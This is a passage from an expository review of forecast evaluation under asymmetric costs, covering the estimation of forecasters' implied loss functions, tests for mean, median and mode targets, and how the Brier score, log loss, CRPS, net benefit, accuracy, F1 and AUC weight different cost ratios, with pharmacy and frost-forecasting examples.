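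For economic growth, researchers disagree even about which direction of error forecasters penalize more. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2014), in *Mincer-Zarnovitz Quantile and Expectile Regressions for Forecast Evaluations under Asymmetric Loss Functions*, found that the Federal Reserve penalized overprediction about 1.5 times as heavily as underprediction. Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2019), in *Interpretation of point forecasts with unknown directive*, studied 176 quarters from 1969 to 2012 and found that forecasts made late in the preceding quarter corresponded to the 59th percentile, with a standard error of four percentage points. Under pinball loss, this implies that underprediction was penalized 1.4 times as heavily as overprediction.

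Forecasts from the middle of the preceding quarter did not fit any constant percentile well, so Schmidt and colleagues let the percentile depend on predicted growth. Their estimates imply these cost ratios under pinball loss:

| Predicted growth | Percentile | Cost of underprediction relative to overprediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46th | 0.85 |
| 3% | 59th | 1.4 |
| 6% | 71st | 2.5 |

With this change, the test no longer rejected rationality. *Federal reserve forecasts*, a working paper that analyzes growth, inflation and unemployment together, also found that the Greenbook was too pessimistic about growth in recessions and too optimistic in expansions.

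A forecaster who exaggerates would produce the same pattern even if the penalties for over- and underprediction stayed the same. Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2,192 daily rainfall forecasts for London from a European weather model. The implied weight on underprediction was 0.42 when the model forecast 1 mm of rain and 0.70 when it forecast 10 mm. The experts who tune the model may prefer to overstate heavy rain, or the model may overstate it unintentionally. Exaggeration is plausible for economic forecasts too. *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) found that IMF forecasts for more than 150 countries overreact to news, and that the overreaction is asymmetric.

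Estimates of a forecaster's loss also change when researchers consider several variables together. In *Asymmetry, Complementarities, and Federal Reserve Forecasts*, Caunedo, DiCecio and colleagues (2017) allowed the loss from an error in one variable to depend on errors in the others. The loss inferred from the Greenbook's unemployment forecasts then looked almost symmetric.

Inferring asymmetric loss is more convincing when the costs have an obvious source. Guler and colleagues studied forecasts that a PC manufacturer shared with its supply chain, and found that the manufacturer treated under-forecasts as about four times as costly as over-forecasts. In *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss*, the estimated asymmetry increased before parliamentary elections, when governments have more reason to care how a budget looks.

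### Choosing among many instruments

The results depend on which instruments are used, and six candidates can form 63 different sets. *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality with Many Moments* (Lee and Wang, 2025) automates the choice. A *moment* is the condition that one instrument imposes on the errors. The method lets each doubtful condition deviate from zero and adds a penalty for these deviations to the quantity it minimizes. It keeps the conditions whose deviations shrink to exactly zero, and sets the penalties to exclude instruments that add no information about α.

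In simulations, this gave more precise estimates than using every instrument and made the test of rationality more powerful. In data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, α was close to 0.5 for real output and prices. For consumption and investment, it clearly differed from 0.5, with more weight on forecasts that were too high.

The selection step makes the test of rationality harder to interpret. A condition may fail because the forecaster didn't have the information, in which case dropping it improves the estimate of α. It may also fail because the forecaster had the information and ignored it, in which case dropping it removes the evidence of irrationality before the test is run.

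### Mistakes that look like caution

The most common objection is that almost any bias can look rational under a flexible enough loss. If the city forgets to include a new tax, its forecasts will be too low by a constant amount. As long as the remaining errors are random and their spread never changes, its errors will look the same as a cautious forecaster's, and no choice of instrument will distinguish the two.

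Changes in uncertainty can separate them, because a rational forecaster's bias grows with the spread of the outcomes. Suppose revenue is normally distributed around the city's unadjusted forecast. The table compares a fixed bias of $3.4 million with the bias that is best under pinball loss with α = 0.2:

| Standard deviation of revenue | Share of forecasts too high with the fixed bias | Best bias at α = 0.2 |
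|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4% | $1.7 million |
| $4 million | 20% | $3.4 million |
| $8 million | 34% | $6.7 million |

With the best bias, 20% of forecasts would be too high in every row. If the record is long enough, a test can therefore detect the forgotten tax by using an instrument that tracks uncertainty, such as the size of recent errors.

Some forecasts fail the test. *Evaluating Federal Reserve predictions of growth in consumer spending* found that forecasts of total spending and spending on durable goods were generally rational under asymmetric loss, but forecasts of spending on services and nondurable goods were not.

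*Testing Forecast Optimality under Unknown Loss* relies on assumptions about the data instead of a specific family of losses. For example, if only the mean of the outcomes changes over time, any loss that depends only on the error leads to a constant bias. A researcher can then test whether anything besides that constant predicts the errors, but forecasts that are off by a constant amount because of the forgotten tax would still pass.

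### Several losses for one record

Even a rational forecaster's errors are consistent with more than one loss function. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who always reports the mean minus a quarter of a standard deviation. If outcomes are normally distributed, this forecast is both the 40th percentile and the expectile with a weight of 0.35 on underprediction. The percentile's loss function penalizes overprediction 1.5 times as heavily as underprediction of the same size, and the expectile's penalizes it 1.9 times as heavily. More data would not show which loss the forecaster uses.

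Knowing that the forecast is a quantile doesn't settle it either. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, discuss losses of the form

[1(y < f) − α] × [ψ(f) − ψ(y)],

where y is the outcome, f is the forecast and ψ is any increasing function. The best forecast is the α-quantile whatever ψ is. Pinball loss is the case ψ(y) = y. Suppose the city forecasts revenue of $100 million and α is 0.2. Under pinball loss, overestimating revenue by $20 million is four times as bad as underestimating it by $20 million. If ψ(y) is exp(y/10) instead, the underestimate is 1.8 times as bad as the overestimate, although the best forecast is still the 20th percentile. An estimate of α therefore doesn't even show which of these two errors the city would rather avoid.

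Researchers can rule out such alternatives by arguing that the loss depends only on the error, but Lieli and colleagues note that researchers seldom make this argument. *On the recoverability of forecasters' preferences*, by Lieli and Stinchcombe, proved that most continuous losses can be recovered in principle if the forecaster faces sufficiently varied situations. The losses behind quantile forecasts are among the exceptions. Schmidt and colleagues recommend estimating which quantile or expectile a forecaster reports, without claiming to know the loss behind it.

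### Means, medians and modes

A forecaster without an asymmetric loss may still make biased forecasts if she reports something other than the mean. Suppose a worker has a 90% chance of earning $4,000 next month and a 10% chance of earning $2,000. If a survey asks what she expects to earn, she may well say $4,000, the most likely amount, or *mode*. The mean is $3,800, so over many such months her forecasts would be $200 too high on average. A researcher who assumed asymmetric squared error would conclude that she minds underestimating her pay more than overestimating it.

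Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, developed a test for surveys that don't specify whether forecasters should report the mean, the median, the mode or a weighted average of the three. For each measure, the test checks whether information available when the forecast was made predicts deviations from it, which are the errors themselves for the mean and only their signs for the median. The mode has no exact equivalent, so the paper approximates it by the center of the short interval most likely to contain the outcome, and shortens the interval as the sample grows.

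The result is the set of targets that the test doesn't reject. If outcomes are symmetric around a single peak, the three targets coincide and the test can't separate them. If the set is empty, the forecasts are not rational for any of the three.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the test to nearly 4,000 earnings forecasts from a New York Federal Reserve survey. It rejected the mean and the median as the respondents' target but not the mode, so they seem to have reported their most likely earnings. Among younger people with below-median incomes, it rejected all three. For the Greenbook's growth forecasts, it rejected the median and the mode but not the mean. This suggests another possible explanation for the 59th percentile that Schmidt and colleagues found. If growth occasionally turns out much higher than expected, a mean forecast is too high more than half the time.

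The test applies only to forecasts of the center of a distribution, so it would not identify the pharmacy's deliberate order of 126 bags as rational. A researcher still has to decide whether a different target or an asymmetric loss is the more plausible explanation.

Survey designers could avoid much of this uncertainty by telling respondents what to report. Patton argues that they should specify the exact loss function, not only the target, because loss functions with the same target can rank imperfect forecasts differently. For forecasts that already exist, Elliott and colleagues call for data on how much forecasters lose from errors of each direction and size.

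## Scoring forecasts when errors cost different amounts

A forecaster who reports the right number for one loss function can score badly under another, and may even lose to someone with much less skill. Suppose a hospital pharmacy has quiet days, when it needs 85 infusion bags on average, and equally many busy days, when it needs 115. On both kinds of day, demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. Anna checks the operating schedule every evening and forecasts the mean for the kind of day that is coming. Ben ignores the schedule and always forecasts 130. A missing bag again costs 9 and a spare one costs 1:

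| Forecaster | Forecasts | Mean squared error | Average cost at 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 85 or 115 | 225 | 59.8 |
| Ben | 130 | 1,350 | 36.3 |
| Anna, if she knows the costs | 104 or 134 | 594 | 26.3 |

Anna does much better than Ben on squared error but worse on pinball loss. The last row shows that she knows more than Ben. Her pinball loss is worse because nobody told her that the pharmacy wanted the 90th percentile.

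Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argued that there are two fair ways to judge point forecasts. The user can announce the scoring function in advance, so that forecasters can adapt to it. Or the user can ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 90th percentile, and choose a score that forecasters optimize, on average, by reporting that quantity. Squared error works for the mean, and pinball loss works for a quantile. Gneiting calls such a score "consistent" for the quantity, which differs from the consistency of surrogate losses. Some quantities have no such score, including conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the losses in the worst few percent of cases.

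Gneiting illustrated the danger with a simulated asset whose price is usually low but sometimes jumps. A statistician knows how the price arises and forecasts its true mean each day. An optimist always forecasts 5, and a pessimist always forecasts 0.05. These are their average errors over 100,000 days:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute error divided by outcome | Absolute error divided by forecast |
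|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician wins only on squared error. The best forecast under absolute error is the median, which is less than half the mean here, so the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician. Dividing the error by the outcome gives very large values on days when the price is almost zero, unless the forecast is almost zero too. Dividing the error by the forecast rewards high forecasts. The statistician could have won on any of these measures if she had known which one Gneiting would use.

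Absolute percentage error was the most common measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, where 44% to 52% of respondents used it. Because it rewards low forecasts, it would be a particularly bad choice for a pharmacy that wants to avoid shortages.

### Probability scores as averages over cost ratios

A probability forecast can serve users with different costs, because each can apply their own threshold. A *proper scoring rule* gives such forecasts the best average score when the forecaster reports the true probability. The many proper scoring rules differ in how they weight the possible cost ratios.

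To see why, scale the costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The decision threshold is then c, and the cost ratio R is (1 − c)/c. Suppose the forecast is p and the event happens. Users whose thresholds are above p fail to act, and each loses 1 − c. Adding up these losses over all thresholds gives

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

If the event doesn't happen, users whose thresholds are below p act unnecessarily, and each loses c:

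∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score is the average squared difference, so it is twice the average cost of the errors when all thresholds from 0 to 1 have equal weight.

Giving each threshold a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)] turns the first integral into −log p, which is the log loss. This weighting counts every doubling of the cost ratio equally, so ratios from 1,000 to 2,000 matter as much as ratios from 5 to 10. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the equivalence with the log loss in a simulated betting game. The gap between a forecast and the best possible one was 0.0891 bits per round, whether calculated from the log loss or from the weighted costs across all thresholds.

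Under mild technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of this kind. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces the result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and co-workers.

If a miss costs 5 to 20 times as much as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from 4.8% to 16.7%, and only 12% of the Brier score's weight falls in that range. Half of the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which suit people who consider a false alarm worse than a miss. A model can therefore have a better Brier score than another model and still be worse for everyone whose cost ratio is between 5 and 20.

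The fruit grower's two one-question decision trees show how this happens. The one that splits at 4°C forecasts a frost risk of 80% or 3.1%, and the one that splits at 8°C forecasts 50% or 1%. The 4°C tree has the better Brier score, 0.043 against 0.058, and the better log loss, but the 8°C tree costs the grower much less at a cost ratio of 10.

### Murphy diagrams and net benefit

One remedy is to look at the thresholds separately. This table gives the cost of each tree's errors per 1,000 nights, on the scale where a false positive costs c and a false negative 1 − c:

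| Cost ratio | Threshold | 4°C tree | 8°C tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 24.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 20% | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 26.7 | 23.3 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 27.3 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 27.6 | 12.4 |

Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, call a graph of such costs against the threshold a *Murphy diagram*. Here the curves cross at a cost ratio of 4. A grower with a ratio between 4 and 99 should use the 8°C tree, and one with a ratio between 1/4 and 4 should use the 4°C tree.

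If one model's curve is never above another's, the first model is at least as good at every cost ratio, and therefore under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues prove a similar result for forecasts of quantiles and expectiles. When the pharmacy forecasts a quantile, the thresholds are numbers of bags, and a threshold of 120 represents the decision whether to stock more than 120. The area under the curve is the average pinball loss. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) also uses the area up to a chosen limit, which scores the forecasts only for users whose thresholds are below that limit.

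In theory, a forecaster who makes ideal use of more information never has the higher curve. Real forecasters seldom make ideal use of what they know, so curves often cross, and random variation in the outcomes can also make them cross. Ehm and colleagues therefore plot the difference between two curves with 95% confidence bands. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) applies the diagrams to insurance premiums and adds that it isn't obvious from them which premiums fit well.

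Medical researchers more often use *net benefit*, which Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed in 2006:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives / R) / number of cases.

Net benefit is measured in true positives per case, so a net benefit of 0.09 is equivalent to finding nine events in 100 cases with no false alarms. At R = 10, the 4°C tree finds 80 frosts with 20 false alarms, for a net benefit of 78 per 1,000 nights. The 8°C tree finds 100 frosts with 100 false alarms, for a net benefit of 90. Heating every night would give about 19, and never heating would give zero.

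Never acting always scores zero, so a forecast with a negative net benefit does more harm than good. At the department's ratio of 10, the Philadelphia homicide forecasts have a total net benefit of 147 − 2,193/10, or about −72 true positives, which is consistent with Seed's conclusion.

Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, show that on the scale used for the trees,

cost of errors = (1 − c) × (base rate − net benefit).

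At any one threshold, the two measures therefore rank models in the same order. A *decision curve* plots net benefit against the threshold, but each point assumes that everybody has the same cost ratio. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, which a young patient might reasonably choose at a risk of 10% and an older one only at 20%. If both have a risk of 15%, only the young patient should have the operation. A clinic that treats both needs a score that covers several cost ratios.

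### Scores for a plausible range of costs

Flores and colleagues propose averaging the cost of errors only over thresholds that someone might use. For cost ratios from 5 to 20, this means raising every forecast below 4.8% to 4.8%, lowering every forecast above 16.7% to 16.7%, and calculating the Brier score as usual. The score ranks models by their average cost in that range. The 8°C tree now ranks first, with an average cost of 17.9 per 1,000 nights, compared with 27.1 for the other tree.

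The restricted score addresses a common medical criticism of the Brier score, that it covers cost ratios no doctor would consider. But it also gives forecasts of 20% and 90% the same score. Both lead to the same decision, but the difference matters to a patient who wants to know her risk.

Zhu and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary by weighting the thresholds with a bell-like curve, the beta distribution. Two of their examples peak at a threshold of 12.5%, or a cost ratio of 7. These examples give 39% and 51% of the weight to cost ratios between 5 and 20, while the Brier score gives them 12%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* objects that most doctors would find it hard to judge how spread out such a curve should be, and that a lower and an upper limit are easier to specify.

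A third option is to average net benefit over the range of thresholds. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) does this using the area under the decision curve. Compared with the restricted Brier score, this multiplies the loss from errors at each threshold c by 1/(1 − c). Between 4.8% and 16.7% the factor only rises from 1.05 to 1.20, so the two scores will usually agree. Near 100% the factor becomes very large, so the range must stop well short of that.

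*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, a 2025 proposal for clinical use, also deals with changes in the base rate. It keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages net benefit over the range of base rates that medical experts consider plausible. Suppose a model comes from a hospital where 10% of patients have a disease, and hospitals with base rates from 5% to 20% want to use it. With R = 9, the treatment threshold is a 10% risk at every hospital. By Elkan's Theorem 2, the model's forecast for a patient at that threshold is 19% where the base rate is 5%, and 4.7% where it is 20%. The quality of the treatment decisions therefore depends only on forecasts between 4.7% and 19%.

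The proposed score adjusts the forecasts to each base rate, applies the threshold and averages the results. It gives equal weight to equal steps in the log-odds of the base rate, so the range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 counts about as much as the range from one in 1,000 to one in 100. A formula with a clipped logarithm produces the average in one step.

The researchers demonstrated this kind of analysis on predictions of death in intensive care. The model ranked patients more accurately among African Americans than among Caucasians, as measured by AUC, but its probabilities were badly calibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. Averaging accuracy over a range of base rates expresses the differences in ranking and calibration in the same unit, so a hospital can compare them. The public data contained too few African American patients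 to support general conclusions.

Theorem 2 assumes that the mix of symptoms within each class is the same everywhere. This is plausible for diagnosing an existing disease but less so for predicting a future event. The proposal also needs a known cost ratio. The researchers worked out a version in which costs and base rates both vary, but they consider its formulas too opaque for practical use.

### Costs hidden in accuracy, F1 and AUC

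Most researchers use none of these scores. In the conference papers that Flores and colleagues surveyed, fewer than 15% of those on yes-or-no classifiers reported a Brier score and fewer than 5% a log loss. The more popular measures disagree about the grower's trees:

| Measure | 4°C tree | 8°C tree |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Cost of errors at R = 10 (lower is better) | 300 | 180 |

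Accuracy puts all its weight on a cost ratio of 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that this makes it a proper score but not a *strictly* proper one, because forecasts other than the true probability can also achieve the best result. Any two forecasts on the same side of 50% score the same.

The cost ratio implied by F1 depends on the model. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the number of forecast events plus the number of actual events. If a case has probability p of being an event, forecasting an event there adds 2p to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half the best F1. A model whose best F1 is 0.8 should use a threshold of 40%, which implies R = 1.5. A model whose best F1 is 0.2 should use 10%, which implies R = 9. The worse the model, the more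 F1 penalizes misses relative to false alarms, although the harm from each error doesn't depend on the model.

Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, criticizes F1 and several similar measures because their best thresholds drift toward 0 or 1 as events become rarer. His alternative keeps a fixed tradeoff between the share of events a model detects and the share of non-events it wrongly flags. He acknowledges that this suits situations where the loss from a miss grows roughly in proportion to the event's rarity. Balancing the training data relies on the same assumption.

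The cost assumptions in AUC are the hardest to see. Flores and colleagues cite a result by the statistician David Hand that for a calibrated model, AUC depends on the average cost of errors over thresholds drawn from the model's own forecasts. The 4°C tree forecasts 3.1% on 90% of nights and 80% on the rest, so its AUC gives 90% of the weight to a cost ratio of 31 and 10% to a ratio of 1/4. For the 8°C tree, 80% of the weight goes to a ratio of 99 and 20% to a ratio of 1. AUC therefore applies different cost ratios to the two trees, none of them the grower's, so the better tree gets the higher AUC largely by luck. AUC makes more sense when capacity is limited and may change, as with intensive care beds, because doctors then need to know which patients are at greatest risk.

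### Asymmetric penalties in proper scores

Proper scores can themselves penalize errors by direction. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied scores for forecasts of a quantity's whole distribution. Two are especially common. Log loss is −log f(y), where f(y) is the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome y. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, is

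∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. This adds up the squared errors of the forecasts for every event of the form "demand is at most x bags".

Suppose demand at the pharmacy is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. One forecaster doubles the variance and another halves it, and both get the mean right. These are their expected losses above that of a perfect forecast:

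| Forecast | Standard deviation | Extra log loss | Extra CRPS (bags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled variance | 28.3 | 0.097 | 0.40 |
| Halved variance | 14.1 | 0.153 | 0.28 |

Log loss favors forecasts that are too wide over ones that are too narrow, while CRPS does the opposite. A narrow forecast gives very little density to outcomes far from the mean, so log loss penalizes it heavily when they occur.

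The CRPS result follows from two properties of the score. Swapping the forecast and the true distribution leaves the extra loss unchanged, and stretching both by a factor of k multiplies it by k. By the first property, a forecast that is k times too wide has the same extra loss as the original forecast would if the true distribution were k times wider. By the second, that loss is k times the loss from a forecast that is k times too narrow. Doubling the variance makes k equal to √2, which is the ratio of 0.40 to 0.28.

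This argument works for any shape of distribution, but whether log loss favors too much or too little spread depends on the shape. Log loss also favors too much spread for the exponential and Laplace distributions, but too little for the inverse gamma and neither for the Cauchy.

For counts, log loss can even penalize low forecasts less than high ones. If a neighborhood's crimes follow a Poisson distribution with an average of one a week, forecasting an average of two adds 0.31 to the expected log loss, while forecasting an average of one half adds only 0.19. A police department that considers low forecasts more harmful would then be using a score that penalizes them less.

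Iacopini and colleagues call CRPS symmetric, in the sense that it penalizes a forecast equally for being shifted up or down by the same amount. They designed an asymmetric score for users who are more concerned about errors in one direction, with a parameter that sets the strength of the asymmetry, and proved that the score is strictly proper.

This is consistent with properness, which guarantees only that the true distribution has the lowest expected loss. All four extra losses in the table are positive. But nearly all forecasts are wrong in practice, and properness doesn't determine which of two wrong forecasts should score better.

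Buchweitz and colleagues found this effect in the rankings of ten leading forecasters of COVID-19 deaths in American states. The four with the widest forecasts ranked an average of two places higher under log loss than under CRPS, while the four with the narrowest ranked an average of 1.75 places higher under CRPS. Ten forecasters is a small sample, but a retail sales competition showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested 30 climate models' forecasts of extreme temperatures. Where a model's spread was too wide, they made it too narrow by the same factor, and the average extra CRPS fell for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, they made it too wide by the same factor, and the average extra log loss fell for all 30.

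These asymmetries can give forecasters a reason to *hedge*, which means reporting something other than their honest opinion to get a better score. A forecaster who is certain of the distribution can't gain by hedging. But suppose past data show a standard deviation of 20 bags, and next year it could equally well be 10 or 40. If the pharmacy's software accepts only a normal distribution, reporting the average variance, (100 + 1,600)/2 = 850, or a standard deviation of 29, gives the lowest expected log loss. Under CRPS the best report is about 23. CRPS favors narrow forecasts when the true standard deviation is fixed, but here the wider possibility produces the larger losses, so reporting somewhat more than 20 lowers the expected loss.

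Whether this is dishonest depends partly on the definition. A forecaster who gives each possibility a 50% chance believes in a mixture of the two normal distributions, and reporting this mixture would score better than reporting any single normal. Buchweitz and colleagues consider a forecaster who knows only that the spread is as likely to rise by a given factor as to fall by it. This forecaster can't work out the mixture, but may know enough to tell in which direction to hedge.

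The choice of score also matters when users average results over series of different sizes. Suppose Anna forecasts better for a large hospital, and Ben is better by the same proportion for a small one. They get the same average log loss, but Anna gets a better average CRPS because CRPS grows with the scale of demand. For the same reason, a forecaster can improve her average CRPS by skipping the most volatile weeks. In an earlier evaluation of COVID-19 forecasters, only 28 of 71 submitted full forecasts for at least 60% of the weeks. Buchweitz and colleagues adopted that evaluation's method of ranking the forecasters separately for each state, date and forecast horizon before averaging, which keeps the largest states and worst weeks from dominating the result.
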